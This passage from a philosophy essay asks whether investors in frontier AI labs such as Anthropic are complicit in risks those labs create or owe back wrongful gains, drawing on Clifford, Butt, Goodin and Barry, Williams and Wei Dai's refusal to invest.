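A trusting buyer would struggle to read the words "if not developed and deployed responsibly" as a reference to other companies, because Anthropic admits in the same warning that its own safeguards might fail. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. The buyer can cite that promise in her defence, but she should remember that it came from the company whose shares she was buying, and that part of the shipowner's mistake was to stop doubting the honesty of the people who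 built his ship.

The warning doesn't by itself make the investor a knowing contributor to a wrong. She learns from it that there is a danger, but not that Anthropic is wrong to take the risk, and Anthropic denies that it is. She could read every word and reasonably conclude that the company is being as careful as anyone could be. But the warning does give her a reason to ask, so if she buys a large stake without looking further, and the company is in fact reckless, she is to blame for her ignorance.

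### Believing what pays

The shipowner saved the cost of an overhaul by believing that his ship was safe, and investors in AI can make far more than that by believing that the labs are safe. Michele Moody-Adams argues that whole groups can fail to see that a practice is wrong when they benefit from it and don't want to see the wrong. Members can deceive themselves without deciding to, because each hears the others say that everything is fine.

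The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Susan, whose libertarian friends tell her she has no obligation to pay tax. She doesn't find their arguments very convincing, but she comes to agree with them because she wants to fit in. Underneath, she still believes she ought to pay. If she doesn't pay, it seems right to blame her, even though she wasn't thinking about that belief at the time. A junior partner at a venture capital firm might dismiss the dangers of AI in much the same way.

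Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invested early in Anthropic, has said that venture capitalists and Silicon Valley technologists tend to deny that AI threatens human survival. He thinks the main reason is that hardly any start-up they have come across did more harm than good, so they find it hard to believe that AI companies could be an exception. Another reason he gives is that people find it harder to raise money if they aren't sure their project will do good.

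If Tallinn is right, most of these investors believe what they say and are generalising from the companies they know, as the shipowner did from his ship's earlier voyages. Past experience is evidence, but the harmlessness of a photo-sharing app is very weak evidence about software that can break into other companies' computers. Investors make their living by spotting exceptions, so they should be able to recognise that AI is different.

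Motivated belief often shows in which claims people check carefully. A venture fund might spend weeks studying a lab's customers, contracts and revenue before it invests, but accept the lab's assurances about safety after one meeting. The fund probably has the time and skill to examine safety too. It may not want to know the answer, or it may intend to invest whatever the answer is.

Critics of AI can deceive themselves too, and another of Clifford's stories applies to them. Agitators on an island accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children from their families. A commission finds the accused innocent, which the agitators could easily have discovered for themselves. The agitators are sincere, but their convictions come from prejudice. Clifford thinks they would have been just as guilty if the accusations had been true.

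Calling a lab's investors complicit in endangering humanity is a grave accusation, and anyone who makes it should do so carefully. Accusers may have reasons to exaggerate, since frightening predictions attract attention and donations. Even the labs may gain from talk of danger, because it makes their products sound powerful. Investors are therefore right to discount some of the warnings they hear. But they can't dismiss all of them just because somebody benefits from them, since people benefit from reassurances too.

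### What a reasonable investor would find out

Harman quotes Rosen's description of the duty to inquire as a duty to do certain things, such as asking questions and stopping to think. It isn't a duty to reach the right answer, and it requires only the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take. A fund about to invest $100 million in a frontier lab could reasonably do the following:

- Read the lab's own account of its risks and safety tests, and at least one assessment by outsiders who have had access to its models.
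- Read an able sceptic and an able critic, then write down its own estimate of the danger and what would change it.
- Ask what the lab does when a model worries it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards. The fund could ask how Anthropic had decided that the safeguards were good enough.
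- Decide whether it would accept a costly delay. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then have reasons to put pressure on the company. A fund that would join in can't rely on Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary.
- Look again regularly. The experts in the Delphi survey gave their answers in 2025. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI tools were helping its researchers.

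It would be unreasonable to expect all this of someone investing a few thousand dollars, who can't question the lab's managers anyway. Spending an evening reading the risk section of the prospectus and a few good articles would be enough. A saver whose index fund holds a tiny stake needs to do even less. Clifford was stricter. He imagined a busy man who said he had no time to study the arguments, and replied, "Then he should have no time to believe." But a busy investor can admit that she doesn't know whether the labs are safe, rather than form an opinion, and take that into account when she decides whether to buy.

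Even a diligent fund will depend heavily on what the lab tells it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies know their models better than anyone, "to the extent that someone understands them". If the fund asks sensible questions and reasonably but wrongly concludes that the risk is very small, it has a good excuse. If it concludes that the risk is one in twenty and invests anyway, it can't plead ignorance and will have to justify taking the risk.

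## Profiting from another's wrong

An investor with a good excuse for backing a reckless lab still has the money she made from it. Suppose she studied the lab honestly, reasonably concluded it was safe, and left her shares to a nephew. He never gave the lab any money or chose to own part of it. If the lab has been doing wrong, he isn't complicit in the wrongdoing, but it may have made him much richer.

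An investor can also be complicit without gaining anything. A fund that knowingly backed a reckless lab is complicit even if it lost everything when the lab went bankrupt. Gaining from a wrong is therefore a separate reason for owing something, and it may apply to people whom no theory of complicity would blame.

### The island and the bribe

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt imagines four people who farm separate plots on an island. Each needs 200 kilos of an edible root a year to survive. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D work less and grow 200 each. D then secretly diverts the island's underground river to water her own land, but she bungles it, so B harvests 400 kilos and C and D harvest nothing. D kills herself, and C will starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos.

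A can spare the food most easily, but Butt thinks B has a special reason to help, because her extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined C. Philosophers call this the beneficiary pays principle.

Butt argues that we can't sincerely condemn an injustice while refusing to undo its effects because we benefit from them. If someone tampers with a will so that you inherit a house meant for another family, it isn't enough to tell that family you're sorry and keep the house.

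Goodin and Barry's running example in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* is a man whose father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. He learns of the bribe at 50, when he finds the cancelled cheque among his father's papers. The applicant who lost the place had an unhappy life and was in and out of jail. The son has done nothing wrong, but Goodin and Barry think he must now disgorge (give up) what he gained. He can't return an education, so he should pay the cash equivalent of what it was worth to him. They add that people should take reasonable steps to find out whether they have gained from a wrong.

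Some gains are too loosely connected to a wrong to count as profiting from it. In another of their examples, someone flies a plane into a building, and you duck into a bar to escape the smoke. You meet a future business partner there and eventually make a fortune. You wouldn't have met without the attack, but nothing taken from its victims has passed to you. A café owner who prospers because a reckless lab opens next door is in the same position, but a shareholder whose shares are worth more because the lab saved money on safety is not.

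### How much a beneficiary owes

Robert Fullinwider objected to the principle with a story about a driveway. His neighbour has paid a construction crew to pave the neighbour's driveway, but while Fullinwider is on holiday, the neighbour's enemy tricks the crew into paving Fullinwider's instead. Fullinwider thinks that it would be generous to reimburse the neighbour, but that he has no duty to do so.

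Butt replies that this objection seems right only because we assume the beneficiary would have to pay the full cost. Suppose the work cost £500, but he would have paid only £200 for it. Paying £500 would make him a victim too, but paying £200 would leave him no worse off than before and let the neighbour recover part of the loss. Butt therefore limits the duty to what the beneficiary can pay without ending up worse off than if the wrong had never happened. Butt also expects the wrongdoer to pay first, if able.

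Goodin and Barry allow for doubt about whether a wrong occurred. If the son found only hints of a bribe, he might put the chance that there was one at 30% and give up that share of what his education was worth to him, which would be $30,000 if it was worth $100,000. They acknowledge that someone who wanted to err on the side of justice would give up the full $100,000. They would also let a beneficiary keep some of a gain that can't be separated from the results of her own work.

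Investors are more like someone who bought a share in the father's scheme than like the son. According to Lawford-Smith's summary, Avia Pasternak argues in *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* that people who knowingly gain from a wrong may owe the victims more than they gained if they seek the gain, want it or could easily have avoided it. An informed venture capitalist fits this description, but the nephew doesn't, at least until he learns where his money came from and decides to keep it.

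### Is it the wrong that matters, or the luck?

Carl Knight points out that examples like the island equally support another explanation. B was lucky and C was unlucky, and perhaps lucky people should help unlucky ones whether or not anybody did wrong. If an earthquake had diverted the river, C would be just as hungry and B would have done just as little to earn her extra food. Robert Huseby rejects the beneficiary pays principle altogether.

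The objection is sharper if we add a fifth islander, whose crop died of blight. The principle is what *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* calls "source sensitive", because it links B to C through the single act that enriched B and ruined C. But it is hard to explain to the fifth islander why that link means C should eat and she should not.

Goodin and Barry think that wrongs differ from accidents. If a clerical error had got the son into Harvard, we would be much more relaxed about letting him keep the benefits. Many countries have public schemes to compensate victims of crime, but Goodin and Barry know of only one general scheme for accident victims, New Zealand's. These examples show that people care about the difference, though not that they are right to. When people are starving, the fifth islander's need seems as urgent as C's. The source matters more once everyone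 has enough, because it then explains why B should repay C rather than share with anyone who has less than she does.

If Knight is right, successful AI investors might owe a great deal even if the labs have done nothing wrong, because the investors have been extraordinarily lucky. But they would owe it to the worst-off people in the world, most of whom would be just as poor if frontier AI didn't exist.

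Defenders of the principle also have to explain which gains create a duty, as Butt acknowledges in *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’* (2014). Barry and Wiens (2014) propose that a beneficiary owes the victims something when receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. If you have a stolen wheelchair, its owner can't get about until you give it back. A glazier who replaces windows that vandals have broken also gains from a wrong, but keeping his fee doesn't prolong anyone's loss. On this test, an investor who sells her shares and puts the money in government bonds might owe nothing, whereas one who uses her profits to finance the lab's next model would sustain the danger.

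Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the best explanations of the duty also imply that victims have a duty to accept the money, according to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*. That seems absurd, since a victim surely may refuse it. A defender could reply that the money is like a debt, which a creditor is free to forgive. This reply is harder for Butt to use. If B must help undo the injustice because she condemns it, then C, who presumably condemns it too, would leave the injustice in place by refusing the food.

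*Scepticism about Beneficiary Pays* grants that the critics have made important points. It describes the principle as applying at least when the people who did the harm can't be made to pay. That is a sensible limit for AI. As long as a lab is worth a trillion dollars or more, anyone it injures should seek compensation from the lab before seeking it from the nephew.

### Do shareholders gain from what the company does?

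Sandbu concludes that profiting from a company's wrongs doesn't make investors responsible for them. Profit also doesn't clearly make shareholders worse than bondholders. Only shareholders earn more when the company makes more, but bondholders are paid first, and some companies pay dividends almost as regularly as interest.

Sandbu mainly questions the idea of profiting "from" a company at all. Most investors expect to make their money by selling to somebody else, so it comes from the next buyer and not from the company. The price they get depends partly on what the company does, but so do the prices of many things unconnected with it, just as shares in a burglar alarm maker may rise with the number of burglaries. Someone who sells a credit default swap, which insures against a company's default, gains and loses much as a lender does, but Sandbu thinks it absurd to hold her as responsible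 as the lender.

A critic might answer that shareholders differ because they have a legal right to payments from the company itself. Sandbu replies that the difference then lies in the legal relationship rather than the profit, so the critic is really talking about complicity.

This is a good argument against blaming people for their profits, but Goodin and Barry don't blame them either. They think the Harvard graduate did nothing wrong but should still give up the money. Their distinction also deals with Sandbu's examples. The alarm company earns its money by selling a useful product, and the seller of default insurance earns hers from somebody who agreed to the contract. In both cases, the investor receives nothing that was taken from the victims.

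The point about resale is more persuasive, but only for people who bought late. If investors expect a lab to make more money by being reckless, the share price will already reflect this, and a new buyer pays for it. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares on the first day of trading, and later sold them for the same amount, gained nothing from the company's conduct, however bad it was. The gain went to the people who sold to her. An early investor can't excuse her profit by saying that it came from another investor, just as a thief's heir can't keep the money from selling a stolen painting on the grounds that the buyer was honest.

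### A million dollars in an early lab

Suppose an investor put $1 million into a lab when it was worth $1 billion. She owned 0.1% of it. The lab has since issued so many new shares that her fraction has halved to 0.05%, and the lab is now worth $1.4 trillion:

0.05% × $1.4 trillion = $700 million

The arithmetic is right, but no single lab fits the figures. The $1.4 trillion is OpenAI's target from September 2026, which it has since lowered. The $1 billion is the valuation of Anthropic's first round, as remembered by someone the company invited to invest in it. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it began trading, so with the same dilution, a stake from that round would have been worth $1 billion.

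These totals could be considerably lower. If the $1 billion didn't include the $124.6 million that the round raised, she bought slightly less than 0.1%, and the $700 million becomes about $622 million. If her share of the company had fallen to a quarter of its original size instead of half, the $700 million would be $350 million. She would also owe tax when she sold.

To find out how much of the $700 million came from a wrong, we have to ask what she would have had without it. This depends on what the lab would have done if it had treated people properly. The figures in the second and third rows are invented:

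| Without the wrong | Her money would be worth | Gain from the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The lab takes more care and is worth just as much | $700 million | Nothing |
| The lab moves more slowly and is worth $900 billion | $450 million | $250 million |
| The lab is never built, and she triples her money elsewhere | $3 million | $697 million |

A defender of the lab would choose the first row, perhaps arguing that customers pay more for AI they can trust. Someone who thinks no company may build such systems yet would choose the third. Someone who thinks the labs should exist but are moving too fast would naturally choose the second. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down suggests he accepts that a safer course was possible, but a lab that slowed down alone might have lost far more value than one that slowed down with its rivals.

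We could instead ask what the lab would have paid to buy everyone's consent to the risk. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. If the lab exposes eight billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and the bill is $80 billion. Our investor's 0.05% of the bill is $40 million. At one in 100,000, the bill is $800 billion and her part is $400 million. If the risk is greater than about one in 57,000, the bill exceeds the lab's value.

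This second method is cruder. Valuing each life at less would reduce the bill, and some of the people at risk would accept better medicine instead of cash. But it shows how much of a lab's value could depend on not paying people for the risk it imposes on them. Even experts who think catastrophe very unlikely usually put the chance well above one in 57,000. If we used their estimates and the whole bill were due, all of the investor's gain would come from the lab's failure to pay it. On Butt's view, she would still owe no more than her gain.

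Limited liability adds to the problem because an investor keeps the gains if the lab succeeds, while strangers bear most of the damage if it causes a disaster.

She may also doubt that the lab is doing wrong at all. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is, and that $250 million of her gain would then be wrongful, she would give up $50 million under Goodin and Barry's method.

### Whom to repay when nobody has been harmed

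Butt's principle doesn't yet require the investor to pay anyone. He restricts it to cases where victims are suffering from an injustice, and by victims he means people who have been both wronged and harmed. A lab that has only endangered people has no such victims, unless being at risk is itself a harm.

The break-ins of July 2026 had victims, but they gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders no obvious profit to disgorge. The shareholders' profits come mainly from building powerful models quickly, and the catastrophe people fear from this hasn't happened.

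Goodin and Barry are more useful here, because they think a person should give up a wrongful gain even when it is unclear who should get it. In one version of the Harvard story, a fire has destroyed the waiting list, so the lost place could have belonged to any of a thousand rejected applicants. In another, ten families paid bribes but only one applicant lost a place. They think all ten graduates should still give up what they gained, and the money left over could go into a fund for later victims or be spent on preventing bribery. They add in a note that the graduates should pay even if the university made the class ten students larger and nobody lost a place.

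That last version most resembles a lab that has endangered everyone without harming anyone. It isn't obviously right, and many people would let the graduates keep their degrees and salaries. But it is hard to accept that people may keep what they gained by endangering others merely because they have been lucky so far.

Paying everyone at risk would be pointless, since $700 million divided among eight billion people is about nine cents each. There are better ways to use the money:

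- She could insure the people at risk. Investors in several labs might jointly buy cover that pays outsiders whose hospital or bank an AI system disrupts. This would work only for limited damage.
- She could hold her gain in reserve until the danger has passed or someone has a claim on it. The reserve shouldn't consist of the lab's own shares, because they would probably become worthless just when victims needed the money. Someone would also have to decide when the danger was over, and the investor shouldn't be that person.
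- She could pay for protection, such as independent testing of models, better security for hospital computers or early warning of new diseases.

Protection seems the best use of most of the money, because it is the only one of the three that could help people who wouldn't survive a catastrophe. But an investor may favour research that also makes her lab's products more valuable, so an independent body should choose the projects. Paying for protection doesn't show that she was right to invest.

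### Owing money and deserving blame

Smith holds that shareholders answer only for wrongful gains. This explains why the nephew might owe something without being to blame, but it gives odd results for people who invest knowing the dangers. Suppose two such investors each put $1 million into equally reckless labs. One makes $700 million and the other loses everything. On Smith's view the second owes nothing, though she did the same thing as the first. She may have no gain to give up, but we can still blame her for her choice.

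Smith's view can also protect the successful investor. Suppose the lab causes $2 trillion of damage and can't pay any of it. Kutz would have shareholders cover the damage in proportion to their shares, so an investor with 0.05% would owe $1 billion, which is more than she ever made. If $250 million of her gain was wrongful, Smith would have her pay only that amount. This limit is fair to someone who inherited the shares, but much less fair to someone who knew what the lab was doing and funded it. Pasternak's argument about voluntary beneficiaries is a reason to make such an investor pay more.

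Lepora and Goodin leave open what complicit people must do, and Lawford-Smith uses the idea of benefit to work it out. She suggests borrowing the duties other philosophers have assigned to beneficiaries, such as compensating victims or offsetting an unfair advantage. She notes that this works only if complicity and innocent benefit differ in degree, so that a complicit person has to do more of the same thing than an innocent beneficiary does.

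They seem to differ in kind as well. Once the nephew has given up his wrongful gain, he has probably done all that his position requires. A complicit investor who gives up all her profits should also stop contributing to the wrong. If she then invests in the lab's next funding round, she is helping to pay for another wrong.

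## Refusing to invest for the sake of clean hands or the message it sends

In 2021 Anthropic invited Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the dangers of AI, to invest in its first funding round, but he declined. If later share issues had halved his fraction of the company, a $100,000 investment would have grown to about $100 million by the time Anthropic listed.

He has since given three reasons:

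- He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough.
- He didn't want to get personally involved in something that, in his judgement, made human extinction more likely.
- He wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour.

Not wanting to signal approval is an expressive reason, meaning it is about what an act expresses. Not wanting to be involved is a matter of integrity, and guarding against bias is a matter of prudence. He could have all three reasons even if his money would have made no difference and nobody would have blamed him for investing. Others who refuse to invest say they don't want dirty money, which is an appeal to moral taint.

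### Moral taint

Moral taint is a stain on a person's moral standing that comes from association with a wrong, through no fault of their own. Appiah's *Racism and Moral Pollution* (1991) uses the older image of pollution. Marina Oshana argues that even things we never chose, such as our family's past, can taint us. She thinks we should feel shame and try to atone, even though we have done nothing wrong.

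Someone might argue from taint to refusing a lab's shares as follows:

1. A person who associates with wrongdoers takes on some of the stain of what they do, even if she doesn't help them.
2. Owning part of a company is a way of associating with it.
3. The lab is doing wrong.
4. People have reason to keep their moral standing free of stains.

She therefore has a reason not to own the shares. Unlike Lepora and Goodin's theory, this argument applies fully to someone who buys from another shareholder and gives the lab no money.

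The first premise is the weak one. Sandbu quotes David Silver's objection that there are "no rules internal to moral taint" for deciding which relationships spread it. People have used this kind of thinking to hold all Jews responsible for the death of Jesus. If a lab's shareholders are tainted, their husbands and wives, the lab's landlord and everyone who uses its chatbot might be too. We could say that only people who help the lab, profit from it or authorise it are tainted, but then taint adds very little to the theories of complicity and benefit.

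Sandbu also thinks taint falls on the wrong people. The public often stigmatises innocent employees of a disgraced company, such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen or the bank Lehman Brothers, while hardly anyone thinks worse of the investors. Similarly, an online argument about whether to stigmatise the AI industry began with a call to condemn the people who lead, staff, fund and lobby for the labs, but nearly all the replies were about the staff.

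The feeling of taint may also be partly a worry about what other people will think. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla (2020), in *Reputation management may explain the apparent contagiousness of immorality*, suggest that this worry could explain why people avoid touching objects they connect with immoral acts. If that is right, an investor who would happily own the shares in secret is concerned about her reputation rather than about whether investing is wrong.

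If owning shares morally taints a person, selling them is an odd remedy because it taints the buyer instead.

Taint may still give someone a modest reason to act. Hudson (1993), in *Collective Responsibility and Moral Vegetarianism*, argues that removing taint is morally desirable but not obligatory. Even this seems to give taint too much weight when someone's only connection to the wrong is a few shares in a fund.

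### The debate about evil companies

Philosophers of business have argued about similar principles since the 1980s. In *The Ethics of Investing* (1987), William Irvine contrasted the principle that it is wrong to invest in an evil company with the principle that it is wrong to enable other people to do evil. These principles can give different answers about buying a lab's existing shares, because the buyer invests in the company but does little to enable what the lab does.

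The rule against investing in evil companies is simple, but it forbids some investments that seem harmless or even admirable, such as a campaigner buying a single share so that she can question the directors at the annual meeting. It also treats companies as wholly good or evil, though a lab may be reckless in training its models and still make a product that helps doctors.

Robert Larmer published a reply to Irvine in 1997. A defender of the rule could say that it is only a presumption, and that the campaigner's purpose overrides it. She could add that it captures something the rule about enabling leaves out. If a friend told us he had bought shares in a company that used slave labour, we would think worse of him without first asking whether he bought them from the company or from another investor.

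But we may be troubled by the friend's attitude rather than his ownership of the shares. We suspect he doesn't care about the slaves. If he had inherited the shares last week and was trying to find out how to get rid of them, we would think no worse of him.

The subtitle of Avery Kolers's *Ethical Investing: The Permissibility of Participation* (2001) raises the separate question of whether a person may take part in something at all. On Kutz's account, the answer depends on what she intends. But she can also object to taking part because of who she is and what she has spent her life on.

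### Integrity

Bernard Williams's best-known example of integrity, from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), is George, a chemist who can't find work. He has small children, and his wife has to support the family. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

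If only results mattered, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objects that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't responsible for the other man's. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments he has built his life around, so he can't treat it as one preference among many and drop it whenever doing so would produce better results.

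Wei Dai's second reason resembles George's. Dai believed that Anthropic would add to the danger, and he didn't want to help bring it about. An investor who refuses can expect to hear an argument like the one George heard, that someone less worried about safety will put up the money instead. Jaan Tallinn led the round and was "of two minds" about it, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He believes that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway.

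Integrity gives George a stronger reason to refuse than it gives most investors, though. He would have spent every working day on weapons he hates, whereas an investor signs a document and then has little to do. Integrity in Williams's sense also depends on what a person already cares about. Someone who has warned about AI for twenty years would betray a large part of her life by funding a lab she thinks reckless, but someone who first read about the danger last month would not, although he might have other reasons to refuse.

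Critics call such a refusal self-indulgent when lives are at stake. Suppose an investor in 2021 had $100,000 and thought a stake in Anthropic had a one in 100 chance of growing to $100 million and would otherwise become worthless. Her expected return was $1 million. If a good health charity can save a life for about $5,000, a rough but common estimate, investing and giving away the proceeds would save 200 lives on average. Giving away the $100,000 at once would save 20. If her money makes no difference to the lab, refusing to invest would therefore save 180 fewer lives on average.

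That is a serious objection, and Williams doesn't claim that integrity always outweighs consequences. In another of his cases, a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers offers to let nineteen go if Jim, who has come across the scene, will shoot one. Williams thinks Jim probably should, though he denies that the answer is obvious. By the same reasoning, an investor who was certain of the figures above would find it hard to justify refusing to invest.

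The case for investing and giving away the returns rests on two uncertain assumptions. One is that the investor's money adds nothing to the danger, which is much less likely in a first round with few backers than in a public offering. The other is that she will give the money away years later, when she is very rich. If she refuses to invest because she distrusts these assumptions, she isn't being self-indulgent.

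Williams also distinguishes between caring about other people and caring about oneself as a caring person. We can often tell which motivates an investor by asking what would satisfy her. If she would be content just to keep her name off the list of shareholders, she is mostly concerned about herself. If she also wants the lab to be safer, and would spend time or money on that, her refusal is part of a wider concern for the people at risk.

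### What a refusal says

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, Thomas Hill (1991; first published 1979) considers people who protest a serious injustice with no reasonable hope of stopping it. Some of us admire them, believing that one "cannot stand silently by". Others think they are taking pointless risks out of a self-righteous wish to be, or look, morally pure.

According to Hudson, Hill answers that symbolic protest can be a way of dissociating oneself from evil, and that wanting to do so is more than self-righteousness. This seems right. Suppose a man's colleagues are bullying a junior employee, and he knows they won't listen to him. If he tells them it is wrong, he won't help her much, but he will make it clear that they aren't acting for him and that he is on her side. He can do that without thinking himself better than they are.

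Hudson applies this idea to a problem very like the small investor's. He spends three dollars on chicken wings every other week, and he is convinced that stopping would have no effect on the poultry industry. But customers could reduce the animals' suffering if they organised themselves, so he argues that they share responsibility for failing to. A customer who gives up factory-farmed meat, or who sincerely tries to persuade the others, may free himself from his share.

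The argument applies less well to AI. Hudson already belongs to the group of people who buy chicken, but someone who has never owned a lab's shares isn't one of its funders, so she has nothing to dissociate herself from. Refusing the shares may not be enough to dissociate her from the lab, either. If she pays $20 a month for its chatbot, she gives the company $240 a year, whereas buying its shares from another investor would give it nothing.

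Wei Dai was in an unusual position because Anthropic had asked him. He says that it invited a number of people from the communities most worried about AI, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. He considered the kinder explanation that the company wanted such people to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, they would have invested through a separate vehicle whose manager held all the votes, and that manager wasn't known for worrying about AI. His expressive reason can be put like this:

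1. Other people would reasonably have taken his investment as a sign that he approved of Anthropic's plans.
2. He didn't approve of them.
3. A person has reason not to give a false impression about something so important.

The argument doesn't require anyone to act on the false impression, just as we have reason not to lie even to people who won't believe us. But it depends on the first premise, which holds for very few investors. People draw conclusions when a well-known critic of AI joins a small private round, but they learn nothing about a stranger's opinion of Anthropic when she buys forty shares through an app, because she might be a believer, a day trader or someone insuring herself against losing her job.

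### The replies to Wei Dai

Wei Dai explained his decision in an online discussion about who should own AI companies, and some participants disagreed with him. One said Dai could have invested and stated publicly that it wasn't an endorsement. His money would have been trivial beside everyone else's, and the founders would have ended up just as rich. The same person thought Dai had already shown he was sincere, and warned against a "purity spiral", in which people compete to have the cleanest hands.

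Another participant answered with four points:

- Early investors are much harder to replace than later ones.
- Many of Anthropic's first employees joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it, so more money from such people would have attracted more talent.
- Companies tend to shut critical investors out of later rounds, and often let them know that they should keep quiet.
- An investor in a leading lab loses money if she campaigns for rules that would reduce its value, and she mixes with people who will press her to take the lab's side.

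The first two points are claims about consequences. If they are true, Wei Dai didn't need to appeal to symbolism, because his name could have helped Anthropic recruit even if his money was insignificant. The third point is the best reply to the suggestion of a disclaimer. A sentence on a website may not undo the impression an investment gives, especially if the investor then says nothing critical for years. Still, the participant who made these points accepted that at least one investor in Anthropic was plausibly right to invest.

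The last point, about bias, was also Wei Dai's third reason, and it has a long history. In 1846, the abolitionist Frederick Douglass toured Britain demanding that the Free Church of Scotland "send back the money" it had accepted from American slaveholders. Critics of dirty money are often accused of puritanism or hypocrisy. *Send Back the Bloodstained Money* argues that Douglass could answer these charges because his main claim was that accepting such gifts corrupts people's political judgement. A church that depends partly on slaveholders' money, for example, will find it harder to judge slavery soundly.

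This is the most practical of Wei Dai's reasons, and it doesn't assume that the lab is doing wrong. It applies most strongly to people whose judgement others rely on, such as safety researchers, journalists and officials. The dentist's opinion of Anthropic matters much less, so he has less reason to protect it.

Refusing to invest can also bias a person. Someone who has turned down $100 million would find it comforting to learn that the company is reckless, because that would justify the sacrifice. But he has no financial stake in whether the company is reckless, and people who know what he gave up can take his bias into account.

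Tallinn suggested that we should choose as if setting a policy for everyone who thinks as we do, because similar people facing the same choice tend to decide alike. One person's refusal to invest would then be matched by many others. Wei Dai declined to use this argument, replying that people differ so much in their values, beliefs and attitudes to risk that his choice was probably linked to hardly anyone else's. He preferred to rely on common-sense ethics.

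### Silent, public and coordinated refusals

A refusal to invest that nobody hears about can preserve a person's integrity, but it can't send a message. *Civil disobedience in a constitutional democracy* makes the same distinction about disobeying the law.

In an example from that essay, a young man who secretly evades the draft may be acting on moral grounds, to avoid complicity in an evil war. He can do this without anyone finding out, but someone who breaks the law as a protest has to do it openly, because the point is to tell the majority that it has acted unjustly.

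Silent refusals are also easy to misread. According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, the investor Anj Midha says he introduced Anthropic to 22 venture capital firms when it was first raising money, and 21 turned it down. Most asked him what GPT-3 was, although it was then OpenAI's best-known language model. An outsider could not have told a silent refusal on principle in 2021 from one of these.

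Wei Dai at first kept quiet about his own refusal to invest. He had formed his view of Amodei's ideas about safety from a private document, and he thought discussing them in public would be bad manners. The earliest public mention he can point to is from 2023. When he brought it up again later, someone asked for older evidence that he had been worried about extinction and hadn't simply expected a poor return. The request was reasonable, since anyone who missed a large gain might want to claim he gave it up on principle. If he had published his reasons in 2021, they would have been more credible and would have reached engineers who were deciding whether to work at the company.

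The reasons a person gives for refusing to invest also matter. In a passage reproduced in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls says that people who break the law in protest should appeal to a conception of justice that their fellow citizens share, not to their personal morality or religion. An investor who turns down shares breaks no law, so she owes the public no such justification, but she would do well to follow the advice. If she says "They won't let outsiders test their models before release" rather than "I couldn't live with myself", which is only about her, other investors can check her claim and the lab could change its policy.

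A coordinated refusal sends the strongest message. If Anthropic did want the approval of people who worried about AI, a joint letter from thirty of them, declining to invest until the company accepted outside oversight, would have been hard to ignore. It might also have changed the company's plans, which would have given the signatories practical as well as symbolic reasons to refuse. Organised campaigns can also use the feelings behind moral taint. For example, *Moral Contamination, Emotion, and the Global Anti-Apartheid Movement* (Manulak, 2024) reports that activists described apartheid as a disease that the world had to isolate.

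People who refuse to invest as a group risk a purity spiral, in which they judge one another by how much each has given up rather than by whether anyone is safer. To influence the lab, they also need to have something it wants. Anthropic's listing was oversubscribed, so losing thirty small buyers would not have mattered to it. A small buyer who objects to what a lab is doing can still decline the shares as a matter of integrity, but she will have to explain her reasons if she wants others to know them.

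## Investing in order to make a lab safer

Some people who fear advanced AI have invested in frontier labs hoping to make them safer. Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as only a pro tanto wrong, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. On their view, if a lab is doing wrong, such an investor may be complicit and still have done the right thing.

### Aid workers and militias

Their example of the Rwandan refugee camps shows how this can happen. Aid organisations that brought food into the camps had to deal with the perpetrators of the genocide who ran them. The food kept families alive, but it also helped the killers stay in charge. An organisation that knew this and stayed was complicit, but if it had left, refugees might have starved. Aid workers disagreed about whether to leave, and the French section of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in late 1994 while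 other sections stayed into 1995.

Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013) On Complicity and Compromise (2)*, quotes from the book's chapter on compromise. A person compromises when she gives up something she cares about on principle to get something that matters more to her. Haggling over a used car doesn't count, because only money is at stake. In one kind of compromise, each side enables the other to do something it considers wrong. An aid organisation makes such a bargain if it lets a militia take some of the food in return for access to the refugees. Lepora and Goodin say that a compromise multiplies responsibility rather than dividing it, because the organisation is then responsible both for the bargain and for what it has helped the militia to do.

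They also think a person can rightly regret a compromise that she was right to make. Suppose one act does 4 units of good and 2 of harm, and another does 1,002 of good and 1,000 of harm. Both do 2 more units of good than harm, but there is still an important moral difference between them. The second is also more sensitive to error. If its harm turns out to be 1,010 units, it does more harm than good, whereas a 1% error hardly matters when the harm is only 2. If the fears about AI are well founded, the potential good and harm of funding a frontier lab are both very large.

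To justify a complicit act, a person has to show that:

1. the good she hopes for depends on her contribution;
2. she has no less tainted way to achieve it;
3. it outweighs the wrong, including any harm that her help adds.

An aid organisation couldn't justify paying a militia in order to feed refugees if another charity was ready to feed them without paying, if the organisation could have taken the food straight to the families itself, or if the militia was using the food to prepare another massacre.

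### Jaan Tallinn's investments

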